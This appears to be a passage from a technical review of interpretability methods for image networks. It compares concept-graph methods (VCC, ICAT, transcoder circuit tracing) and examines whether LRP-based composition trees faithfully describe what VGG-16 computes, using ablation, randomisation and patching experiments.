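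$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ contains the activations of the autoencoder's units, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one unit. Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$ while a penalty keeps most units at zero. Some versions keep only the $k$ largest activations instead of using a penalty.

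### Visual Concept Connectome

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) introduced one of the first methods to link directions across several layers. The method builds a graph for a class from a set of images of that class, and finds the nodes in two rounds of clustering.

The first round divides each image into segments. The program starts in the highest selected layer and groups positions with similar activations. It then uses each group as a mask in the next selected layer down and clusters the activations inside it. A segment that covers a bird might split into a head and a wing. The silhouette method, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them, determines the number of segments.

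In the second round, the program blacks out everything outside a segment, enlarges the result to the network's input size and runs it through the network again, up to the layer where it found the segment. It averages the activations over all positions and applies k-means to the averages from all images. It then removes noisy clusters, and the remaining centroids are the layer's concepts. Isolating the segments keeps their surroundings out of the concepts, but the concepts then come from partly black images, which the network may process differently from photographs.

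The edges come from Interlayer Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (ITCAV). For a lower concept $a$, the program trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept's segments from those of random images. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $V_a$, points towards the concept. For an upper concept $b$ with centroid $q_b$, the program then tests whether moving the lower layer's activations $h$ a little way along $V_a$ would bring the upper layer's activations $f(h)$ closer to $q_b$:

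$$S(x) = -\nabla_h \lVert f(h) - q_b\rVert_2 \cdot V_a$$

The edge is the share of the upper concept's segments $M_b$ for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$e_{a\to b} = \frac{|\{x\in M_b : S(x) > 0\}|}{|M_b|}$$

(The paper prints the sensitivity without the minus sign, but the sign is needed for a positive value to mean a move towards the upper concept, as the paper explains it.) If the sensitivity is positive for 40 of 50 segments, the edge is 0.8. The program repeats the calculation with different random images and discards edges that are not statistically significant.

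An ITCAV edge measures how consistently the lower concept would help, but not by how much. In the earlier example of a car channel that computes 3 · headlight + 2 · window + wheel − 2 · fur, suppose that a stronger response always brings the activations closer to the "car" centroid. Headlights, windows and wheels would then each have an edge of 1, and fur would have an edge of 0. Headlights would have an edge of 1 even if no segment contained a headlight, because the gradient measures the effect of adding one. The edges are therefore closer to the signs of the weights than to CRP's shares, and they do not add up to 100%.

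Kowal and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks, including VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNetv3, and to two transformers, ViT-b and MViT. Their graph for "tow truck" covers every convolutional layer of VGG16, so it reaches earlier layers than the published CRP trees. In the second layer, a concept for green and brown oriented texture draws on oriented patterns and the colour brown from the first layer. In the ninth layer, "wheel on the road" draws on wheels and regions of asphalt. The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and one for the background, including road, trees and people. Both concepts strongly affect the class.

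The method produces a graph for any class and network, so the researchers could also compare the shapes of the graphs. They counted the concepts in each layer and measured the branching factor, which reflects how many concepts in one layer connect to a concept in the next. In four-layer graphs averaged over 50 classes, later layers had fewer concepts and stronger edges than early layers. The branching factor fell from layer to layer in the convolutional networks but stayed level in the transformers until the final layer. In that layer, all the networks had about two concepts, usually the object and its background. In graphs of all layers, made for ten classes and three networks, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network.

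Some of these patterns may come from the clustering. The silhouette method and the removal of noisy clusters affect how many concepts are found in each layer, so a tendency to stop at two clusters would also produce an object and a background in the last layer. Repeating the counts with a different clustering method would show how much of the pattern comes from the networks.

The graphs can also help locate a mistake. ResNet50 classified a picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The researchers compared segments of the picture with the concepts in the graphs for both classes. The wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, while the collapsible hood and the background were closest to rickshaw concepts from the second selected layer onwards.

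A graph of four layers took 15 minutes to compute, and a graph of all layers took 36 hours. Each class needs its own clustering, so a wheel is one node in the graph for tow trucks and a separate node in the graph for buses, even if the network represents both wheels the same way.

### Generalised integrated gradients

One dictionary for all classes would remove this duplication. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) fit such a dictionary to each of several layers of ResNet50, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They take one pre-ReLU activation vector per image and layer. They are more likely to sample it from a position that contributed more to the network's output, because positions chosen uniformly at random would mostly fall on backgrounds such as sky.

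Bisecting k-means then produces eight times as many directions as the layer has channels. The last stage of ResNet50 has 2,048 channels and gets 16,384 directions, which leaves an average of only about three of the 50,000 vectors per cluster, so some centroids may represent particular photographs rather than general concepts. For each new image, the Lasso expresses the vector at every position as a mixture of these directions.

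The edge formula adapts integrated gradients, an established way of dividing a network's output among its inputs. Multiplying an input by its gradient at a single point can give the wrong amount. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, u − 1) and u is 3, its output is 2, but the gradient is 1, so multiplying it by u gives 3. Integrated gradients use the average gradient as u increases from 0 to 3. The gradient is 0 for the first third of this path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct 2.

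Let $u_{pq}$ be the coefficient of lower direction $q$ at position $p$, and let $\mathbf{w}_i(\alpha)$ be the upper layer's vector at position $i$ when the program multiplies all the lower coefficients by $\alpha$. With $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_t$ as the upper direction, scaled to length 1, the edge is

$$\text{GIG}(q\to t) = \sum_p u_{pq}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial u_{pq}}\sum_i \langle \mathbf{w}_i(\alpha),\, \bar{\mathbf{v}}_t\rangle\, d\alpha$$

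The angle brackets denote projection onto the upper direction. The edges into $t$ sum to the total projection with the full coefficients minus the total projection with all of them at zero. Individual edges can be negative, so the graph can include inhibition, which the z⁺-rule omits. Skip connections need no masking, since the formula treats everything between the two layers as one function.

Unlike CRP, this calculation does not link edges between two hidden layers to a class. The class's predicted probability is the target only for edges that connect a direction to the class. Strong edges from "eye" to "dog's head" and from "dog's head" to "foxhound" therefore do not show how much of the foxhound's probability came from the eye through the head. A CRP condition set that lists both the eye and head channels would measure the corresponding amount.

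The graphs run from `layer1.2`, the last block of the network's first stage, through five more blocks to the class. For a foxhound, the nodes include "eye", "rounded cone", "dog leg" and "dog body", in order from lower to higher layers. The image closest to the "rounded cone" direction is a folded human arm, and the shared shape is clear only from the other nearest examples. In a graph for the house finch and the junco, the two classes share nodes such as "round head" and "bird chest". Layers have thousands of directions, but this graph shows only the five most important per class and the three most important shared ones.

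### Interlayer Concept Attribution

Two years later, the same group changed the edge formula. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, keep the bisecting k-means and the Lasso but measure the upper concept by its angle instead of its projection. Their method, Interlayer Concept Attribution (ICAT), runs the rebuilt lower activations through the part of the network between the two layers and computes an alignment score:

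$$S = \sum_i u_{it}\,\cos(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i,\,\mathbf{v}_t)$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the resulting vector at position $i$, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the upper direction and $u_{it}$ is its coefficient at that position. The cosine is 1 if the vector points exactly along the direction, and the coefficient gives more weight to positions where the concept is strong. The edge from lower direction $q$ is then

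$$\text{ICAT}(q\to t) = \sum_p \text{AT}(u_{pq},\, S)$$

where AT can be any method that divides a score among inputs. The researchers chose integrated gradients after comparing several methods, LRP among them, in a test that removes and restores lower concepts.

ICAT uses the cosine instead of the projection because the cosine does not depend on how large the activations are. But this can make an irrelevant lower concept count as an opposing one. Suppose an upper layer has two channels, and the target direction is the first of them. One lower concept adds 3 to the first channel and another adds 4 to the second, so the upper vector is (3, 4). Its projection onto the target is 3, all of it from the first concept. Its cosine with the target is 3/5, which would rise to 1 without the second concept. ICAT therefore counts the second concept against the target, although that concept does not reduce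 the projection.

Each node also has a picture of the pixels that produced it, which the researchers call its instance-specific effective receptive field. This requires a relevance score for the whole vector at a position, but LRP gives one relevance per channel, and researchers can combine these in different ways. Suppose two channels have relevances of 1 and −1 at one position, and 0.4 and 0.4 at another. Summing the values ranks the second position higher (0.8 against 0), while summing their absolute values ranks the first higher (2 against 0.8).

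Kim and colleagues avoid this choice in convolutional networks by comparing vectors directly. If lower position $i$ contributes the vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ to the upper vector $\mathbf{v}$, its share is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\langle\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i,\,\mathbf{v}\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

For example, if two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the vector (3, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. The shares always add up to 1, as they do under LRP's proportional rule without a bias.

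In a graph for the house finch, a low-level "red" concept was important for the class and fed into "bird chest" in a higher layer, although red covers little of the mostly grey picture. The researchers also examined a picture labelled "tiger cat" that ResNet50 had classified as a boxer, a breed of dog. Its graph had two main routes, one from the lower half of the picture through striped legs and faces to "tiger cat", and one from the upper half to "boxer". The researchers say their graphs offer plausible explanations and do not claim to have formally identified causes.

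### Nodes and relevance in a vision transformer

All-layer ICAT graphs also exist for a vision transformer, ViT-g-14. Instead of convolutional channels, it has one vector per image patch, called a token, and usually an extra class token that summarises the image. Attention layers mix information between tokens, and small fully connected networks called MLPs process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to its input, as a ResNet block does, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

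In vision transformers, each coordinate of the tokens has a value for every patch, so it resembles a channel. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes individual neurons in these models as more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks. In the study's blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found sparse autoencoder units easier to interpret than neurons, in every layer. These units are therefore more often used as nodes.

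Naming such a unit takes extra care because attention can move information away from the patch it came from. Kim and colleagues found a unit in CLIP's image encoder whose most active patches seemed arbitrary. They traced its activation back to the pixels and found that it came from three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the numeral 3 on a ball in a third, so they named the unit "Three". Cropping the images around the most active patches, as one does for a convolutional channel, would have hidden this pattern.

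Tracing evidence back through a transformer requires an addition to LRP. An attention layer computes the output for token $j$ as

$$\mathbf{o}_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ carries information from token $i$ and the attention weight $A_{ji}$ determines how much of it token $j$ receives. LRP can divide the sum among its terms. Each term, however, is a product of two quantities that the network computed from the picture, whereas in a convolution one of the two is a fixed weight. If $A_{ji}$ is 0.5 and a coordinate of $\mathbf{v}_i$ is 6, their product is 3, and it would vanish without either factor. Giving each factor the full 3 would double the relevance. Giving all of it to $\mathbf{v}_i$ would conserve the total but leave unexplained why token $j$ attended to token $i$.

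In 2024, Achtibat and several of his CRP co-authors published AttnLRP, which extends LRP to attention layers while conserving relevance. AttnLRP assigns a relevance to every coordinate of every token. To get one number per patch, the ICAT researchers took the square root of the sum of the squared relevances, which discards their signs. When they traced units such as "Three", AttnLRP identified the responsible patches better than the alternatives they tried, including integrated gradients.

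### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not the computation that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. A transcoder is a similar network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of the transcoder's units active at a time. Researchers can study these units in place of the MLP.

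This makes edges between units almost as simple as those between neurons. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the unit responds to its input, and a decoder vector, which is what the unit adds to the residual stream. For a lower unit $s$ and an upper unit $t$ at the same token, *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the edge as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\bigl(\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}\cdot \mathbf{f}_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\bigr)$$

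Only the activation $a_s$ depends on the input. The product of the two vectors in brackets acts as a fixed weight, so the formula has the same form as the contribution $z_{ij} = a_iw_{ij}$ from which LRP starts. A researcher can therefore read the product in brackets as a general connection, like the weights in the circuits of Olah and colleagues, and the whole formula as the connection in one image.

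*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The edges also account for the layers between the two units. The method holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the given input, which makes the calculation linear, so the edges into a unit add up to its value before the ReLU. The graph shows how information passes through the attention layers but does not explain the attention weights.

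A separate vision encoder first turns the picture into 256 tokens for the model's language component. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders for the language component's 34 MLPs but none for the encoder. Their circuits therefore show what the language component does with an encoded picture. The steps that a CRP tree covers, such as combining scales and eyes into a lizard's head, take place mostly in the encoder, which they did not trace.

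They found that units combining visual and semantic information appeared only from about layer 20. For example, an image of Mars activated a unit for space shuttles, although it showed no shuttle. They also looked into why the model counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand. Units for hands in general strongly activated units for "five", while visual units for the digit 6 were only as active as those for unrelated numbers.

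Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 graphics cards. A graph for one simple question took 20 minutes, and collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 units took another 20 hours on one card. People then grouped the units into circuits by hand. By comparison, the forty passes of a CRP tree for VGG-16 take about a second on a much older card, although VGG-16 is a far smaller network.

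### Circuits in image-only transformers

Similar graphs exist for networks that only process images. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the vision encoders of CLIP and DINO to study how these networks recognise abstract concepts such as "angry" in icons. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and units for objects such as fire or a face came before the abstract concept. The networks processed icons with written words by a different route, from visual features to text.

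To measure a unit's importance, they start with a value of 1 at the output and pass it down, dividing it at each unit among the inputs with positive edges, in proportion to those edges:

$$\text{MF}(s) = \sum_t \frac{A_{s\to t}^+}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}^+}\,\text{MF}(t)$$

This is the z⁺-rule with transcoder units in place of neurons, so it also leaves out inhibition. The naming method addresses a problem that CRP trees have with polysemantic channels. A unit that responds to both red and circles gets the label "red" in an icon without circles. The label depends on a language model's list of what is visible in each icon.

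*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* covers an ordinary transformer classifier as well as CLIP and DINOv2. Its nodes are sparse autoencoder units in the residual stream of every layer, averaged over all tokens. The importance of an edge from unit $u$ to unit $d$ is

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the unit's median activation across the dataset. Like CRP's edge relevance, the formula includes the effect of the upper node on the class. Its baseline is different, since a unit at its usual level gets no credit even if its activation is high.

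The program builds a merged graph by first selecting the top $k$ units of the last layer. In each layer below, it ranks units by the sum of their edges to the units already selected and keeps the top $k$. If the merged graph contained all ten sub-channels from the earlier example, it would also contain channel W, which would rank first by the sum of its edges.

The study also built such circuits from ordinary neurons. In the transformer classifier, circuits of neurons reproduced 61.4% of the class score, averaged over different circuit sizes, while circuits of autoencoder units reproduced 94.1%. The gap was wider in CLIP, where neurons reproduced 32.4% and autoencoder units 82.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because each of its units can affect every coordinate of the residual stream, so its circuits can preserve more information than circuits with the same number of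 neurons. The result is still good evidence for using directions in transformers, but it doesn't show that directions would help as much in VGG-16, whose channels are already easier to interpret.

### What a fitted dictionary costs

A dictionary only approximates a layer's activations, whereas channels reproduce them exactly because they are the activations. Kim and colleagues measured this error in ResNet50 as the length of the difference between the original and rebuilt vectors, divided by the length of the original. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and replacing the vector with zeros would give an error of 1.

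| Dictionary | `layer1.1` | `layer2.2` | `layer3.2` | `layer4.2` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisecting k-means | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | not computed |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.90 | 1.25 | 1.53 | 0.48 |

In three of these four layers, the sparse autoencoder did worse than a row of zeros. This is probably due to how the group trained it, since the study of vision transformers used only autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Even bisecting k-means has an error of 0.69, which means that nearly half of the vector's squared length is missing.

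Generalised integrated gradients and ICAT both calculate edges from the rebuilt activations, so whatever the dictionary misses has no node and no edge. The graph doesn't show when the missing part contains a concept that the network depends on. Yang and colleagues add an error node for each transcoder, which shows how much of a unit's activation comes from outside the dictionary, but nobody can name what that node represents.

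Fitting a dictionary also involves choices that aren't needed when using channels, such as which images to use, how many directions to fit and how sparse to make them. As the example with fur and stripes showed, changing one direction can alter the edges of another. Researchers who fit their own dictionaries to the same network may get different nodes, whereas applying CRP to its channels gives the same percentages if the photograph and rules are the same. The dictionary that scores best may also not be the easiest to understand. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 tests, the sparse autoencoder scored better than clustering in the last stage of ResNet50, but its concepts for a grasshopper seemed less convincing to them.

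For VGG-16, it therefore makes sense to start with a tree of channels and fit a dictionary only where the reference examples suggest that a node represents several concepts or shares one with other channels. In a transformer, where single neurons are harder to interpret, it makes sense to fit a dictionary from the start. Fitting the dictionary several times from different random starting points would show which edges recur across fits.

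## Whether a composition tree describes what the network computes

A composition tree describes what the network computes only if its channels matter to the prediction, its edges show what each upper channel depends on, and nothing important is missing. Each of these claims can be true without the others. The channels for wood and feathers could be important for the class "Bee Eater" even if the "animal on branch" channel took most of its input from elsewhere. The edges could be right even if the root hardly affects the class, or if the tree covers only a tenth of the root's input. Published experiments support the claim about channels much better than the claims about edges and completeness.

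### Why a correct total proves little

Conservation does not prove that LRP has divided the score correctly, as the earlier rule based on absolute contributions showed. Any rule of the form

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = q_{ij}\,R_j, \qquad \sum_i q_{ij} = 1$$

conserves relevance, whatever the numbers $q_{ij}$ are. A program could draw them at random and rescale them, or it could give everything to the input that comes first in the alphabet. The table compares three such rules in the original toy network, where P has a relevance of 4 and Q has 6. The last row comes from setting each channel to zero and running the network again.

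| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance in proportion to contributions | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Relevance in equal parts to all connected inputs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| All relevance to the alphabetically first input | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Fall in the score without the channel | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but only the proportional rule predicts what happens when a channel is removed. It does so here because the toy network has no biases and its ReLU never sets a sum to zero. VGG-16 has biases and millions of ReLUs, and the published trees use the z⁺-rule instead of the proportional rule, so experiments are needed to check whether those trees predict the effect of removing a channel.

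Heatmaps raise the same problem. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compares several propagation rules on VGG-16 and tests their faithfulness separately. The test blurs patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 200 photographs, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant patches. A rule does well if the score falls quickly when the most relevant patches are blurred first and slowly when the least relevant are blurred first.

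### Switching off the most relevant channels

Achtibat and colleagues apply the same idea to channels and call it filter flipping. For each photograph, they rank a layer's channels by their relevance for the predicted class. They set the most relevant channel to zero, then the next as well, and so on, recording the network's output after each step. If the output falls quickly, the prediction depends on the top-ranked channels.

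They used 250 random ImageNet photographs and restricted the test to predictions with a confidence above 50%. The results for the 512 channels of `features.28` in VGG-16 were:

| Percentage | Channels that carry this share of the positive relevance | Channels whose removal lowers the output by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

Removing the 14 most relevant channels, less than 3% of the layer, destroyed most of the output. When the researchers started with the least relevant channels instead, the output fell below 15% of its original value only after they had removed 508. This is partly because they removed channels with negative relevance first. These channels are evidence against the class, so removing them usually raises the network's confidence in it. About 300 channels were not involved in a typical prediction.

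The large difference between the two orders is good evidence that relevance identifies channels that matter, but the network may still use more than 14 channels. Removing those 14 lowers the output by 85%, even though it takes 58 channels to account for 85% of the relevance.

The softmax may explain some of the gap. The paper calls the measured output both a logit (the score before the softmax) and a confidence. Suppose a network has two classes with scores of 10 and 8. The softmax gives the first class a probability of 88%. Removing channels that contribute 3 of the first class's 10 points lowers its score to 7 and its probability to 27%. The probability falls by 69%, although the channels contributed only 30% of the score. The ReLUs in the fully connected layers can add to the gap, because a neuron that needs several channels at once stops responding when one of them is missing.

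Achtibat and colleagues repeated the test in `features.14` and `features.0`, where switching off a few of the most relevant channels also caused large drops. Relevance was spread over more channels in `features.14` than in `features.28`, so a reader would have to look at more channels to account for the same share of a prediction.

Removing any set of strongly active channels might do similar damage, so the test should be compared with one that ranks channels by activation. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* reports this comparison for four networks that outline or locate objects. The researchers switched off channels in various layers for 100 predictions and combined the drops in output into one score per network, which is higher when the output drops faster. The γ-rule in the table favours positive contributions without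 discarding the negative ones.

| Ranking of the channels | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z⁺-rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Largest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Every LRP rule beat both activation-based rankings in all four networks. The same was true when the researchers began with all channels at zero and restored the most relevant ones first. In a picture with several objects, many active channels respond to something other than the object the researchers want to explain, and ranking by relevance filters these out.

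In three of the four networks, the ε-rule was more faithful than the z⁺-rule, which the published composition trees use between convolutional layers. But the ε-rule is noisier. In UNet, its scores varied more than twice as much between predictions of the same class as the z⁺-rule's. The z⁺- and γ-rules also often did better than the ε-rule once many channels were turned off.

These experiments measure how channels affect the network's output, so they test the method's rankings and not any particular tree.

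### The dispute over randomised weights

Another way to test an explanation is to damage the network and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap stays the same after the upper layers are randomized, it cannot depend on what those layers had learned.

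Sixt and colleagues turned this into an objection to LRP in *When Explanations Lie*. They found that heatmaps from several methods, including the z⁺- and αβ-rules, barely changed when they randomised the later layers. Their theorem about products of non-negative matrices, described earlier, may explain this, since it implies that the upper layers lose their influence further down.

Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) that the test is flawed, partly because useless explanations can pass it. A program that draws a new random picture each time produces completely different heatmaps before and after the randomisation, so it scores very well.

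They also argue that a correct explanation should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised. The activations below those layers stay the same, and a channel with a large activation will probably still contribute a lot through random weights. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and each receives a random weight from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The first channel makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time, so a faithful method would often rank it first in both the trained and the randomised network.

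Several of these researchers also developed LRP or CRP, but that does not affect whether their arguments are valid. The arguments show that passing the test is not enough and that some similarity after randomisation is legitimate, but not that heatmaps from the z⁺-rule change as much as they should. The flipping scores help because they measure the effect on the output directly. The z⁺-rule did better than activation in all four networks, so its relevances carry information about what the upper layers use. It did worse than the ε-rule in three of them, as one would expect if some of this information were lost on the way down.

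The objection matters less for composition trees than for heatmaps. If the calculation starts from the root's own activation, the layers above the root play no part in it, so randomising those layers *should* leave the tree unchanged. Randomising the weights of the root's own filter would be a more useful check. The edges would change under the z⁺-rule, because the contributions depend directly on these weights, but not under the flat rule.

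If the calculation starts from the class, the z⁺-rule may weaken the class's influence on the percentages. A researcher can check for this by comparing the trees for two different classes.

### A share is not an effect

Even a perfectly calculated share does not show how the output would change if the channel were removed. Suppose an upper neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 5), and *a* and *b* are both 5. Removing either input reduces the output from 5 to 0, as with the earlier neuron that needed both wood and feathers. But the z⁺-rule gives each input half of the relevance, because it ignores the bias.

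Both results are reasonable, but they measure different things. Removing either input lowers the output by 5, because each is useless without the other, so the two effects add up to 10, twice the output. Shares have to add up to the output, so they cannot both be 5. Half each is also the Shapley value, since an input adds nothing when it comes first and 5 when it comes last, an average of 2.5. A label of 50% on an edge can therefore be a fair division of credit, but it does not mean that half of the activation would remain without the lower channel.

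An effect can also be much smaller than the share of relevance. Suppose a max-pooling window covers two positions of a channel, with an activation of 5 from feathers at one and 4.9 from a branch at the other. Pooling keeps the 5, and LRP usually passes all of the relevance to that position, so the feathers receive all of it. But without the feathers, the window would still output 4.9, a loss of only 0.1.

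Near ties of this kind occur in real photographs. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed VGG-16's score by a median of only 0.000005, but it changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows, about one in 550. Relevance can therefore take a different route through a pooling layer even when the prediction barely changes.

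The size of an effect also depends on the replacement value. If *a* averages 4, a researcher could replace it with that average instead of 0. The output would then fall from 5 to 4, an effect of 1 instead of 5. Setting a channel to zero shows what the upper neuron would do if the lower channel were silent, while using the average shows how much the channel's unusual value on this photograph matters. Researchers reporting an ablation have to state which replacement value they used.

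### Testing an edge

Filter flipping could be adapted to test edges. A researcher would set one lower channel to zero, measure how far the upper channel's activation falls, and restore the lower channel before testing the next. If edge relevance is a good guide to a channel's influence, zeroing the channels with the largest edges should cause the largest falls. The researcher could also remove the channels cumulatively, as in filter flipping, and compare removal in order of edge relevance with removal in order of activation or in random order.

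For two neighbouring convolutional layers, simple arithmetic predicts much of the outcome. An upper neuron $n$ adds up the contributions of all lower channels, so without channel $i$ its sum falls by exactly that channel's contribution, $c_i(n)$. If the neuron is active and has the sum $z_n$, its activation falls by

$$\Delta_i(n) = z_n - \max\bigl(0,\; z_n - c_i(n)\bigr)$$

Suppose a neuron receives 6 from a wood channel, 4 from a feather channel and −3 from a channel for red, and has a bias of −2. Its activation is 5, and the calculation starts from this value.

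| Lower channel | Message, proportional rule | Message, z⁺-rule | Fall in activation without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Feathers | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Red | −3 | 0 | −3 (a rise to 8) |

The proportional rule matches the effects except for wood, where the ReLU stops the activation from falling below zero. The z⁺-rule ranks wood and feathers correctly but underestimates both effects, and it misses the inhibition by red.

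Within a single neuron, the z⁺-rule ranks the supporting inputs in the order of their contributions. Over several positions, however, its order can differ from that of the proportional rule, as in the earlier example with feathers and a branch. Measuring how often this changes the top three branches in real photographs would take little computation. For one channel of `features.28`, calculating all the contributions from `features.26` takes about 900,000 multiplications per photograph, a tiny fraction of the number in a normal run of VGG-16.

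Edges lower in the tree are harder to test because a channel two layers below the root can affect it through many intermediate channels. Setting that channel to zero blocks all of these paths at once, while the tree lists them separately. The appropriate technique is path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as intervening on one path while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

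In the toy network, setting B to zero lowers the score by 2.5. Removing B only from P's input, while Q still receives it, lowers the score by 1, which equals the relevance that B received through P. An edge in a tree should be compared with this second number, because an ordinary ablation, which also removes B from Q's input, could make a correct edge look wrong.

No one appears to have published an edge ablation of a CRP tree. The filter-flipping experiments measure the class output, while Kwon et al. and Mu et al. removed edges from graphs they built with other methods. The proportions in the three published trees therefore rest on the definition of the z⁺-rule and on how plausible the sub-concepts look.

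### Insertion and deletion between layers

In the closest experiment, which concerns concept directions, Kim and colleagues tested how well several attribution methods predict what an upper-layer concept depends on. They ran the test to choose a method for the edges of their ICAT graphs, using ResNet50, 100 ImageNet validation images and pairs of layers between `layer1.2` and `layer4.2`.

For each upper concept, they ranked the lower concepts by the strength of their edges to it. In the deletion test, they set the lower concepts' coefficients to zero in this order and ran the rebuilt activations through the part of the network between the two layers. After each step, they recorded the largest cosine between the upper concept's direction and the vector at any position. In the insertion test, they started with no lower concepts and added them in the same order.

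They compared five methods: integrated gradients, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT (which divides the change from a reference input) and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values). They adopted integrated gradients because it produced the sharpest fall and the fastest rise. Its insertion curve sometimes rose above the value for the intact set of concepts when the supporting concepts had been restored but the opposing ones had not. The curve returned to that value once the opposing concepts were restored too.

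This is evidence against LRP as the best method for edges, but the setting differs from a CRP tree in ways that could affect the result. The nodes are directions from a fitted dictionary, and the test runs on reconstructed activations that lack part of the original. The target is a cosine, which can fall because an unrelated channel has grown. Integrated gradients can divide the value of any smooth function among its inputs, whereas the usual LRP rules apply to weighted sums, which a cosine is not. A fairer test of CRP would use channels as nodes and the upper channel's activation as the target.

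### Relevance patching

Researchers who study language models have compared LRP with actual interventions more directly. Their standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces the activation of one component with its value for a second input and measures how the output changes. Testing every component this way requires a separate run for each. Attribution patching is a faster estimate. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output $\mathcal{L}$:

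$$\hat c = (a^{\text{patch}} - a)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

The gradient describes only very small changes, so the estimate can be poor. For edges between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between the estimates and the results of activation patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice the real effects. For one edge with a very high estimate, the effect levelled off as the researchers gradually changed the input, which a straight-line estimate cannot reflect.

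Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a number from LRP. The relevance of a component can be written as $R = a\rho$, where $\rho$ is the relevance per unit of activation. Their method, relevance patching, estimates the effect as

$$\hat c = (a^{\text{patch}} - a)\,\rho$$

For example, a component with an activation of 2 and a relevance of 3 has $\rho = 1.5$. If its activation for the second input is 1.2, the estimated change in the output is −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2. Like attribution patching, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

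The researchers tested relevance patching on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to predict the recipient's name. They used eight language models and 100 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists relevance patching among the methods that make circuit discovery more faithful.

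Relevance can therefore predict the results of interventions very well, but this success does not carry over directly to VGG-16. In an active ReLU neuron, the activation $a_j$ equals the sum $z_j$, so the proportional rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j\rho_j = a_i\sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\rho_j$$

Programs also calculate gradients with the sum on the right, so in a plain ReLU network, relevance patching with the proportional rule is the same as attribution patching. Relevance patching improves on attribution patching in language models because it has special rules for components that VGG-16 lacks, such as attention, smoother activation functions and layers that rescale their input for each text. The z⁺-rule would give a different $\rho$, but without a test there is no reason to expect it to reach 0.956.

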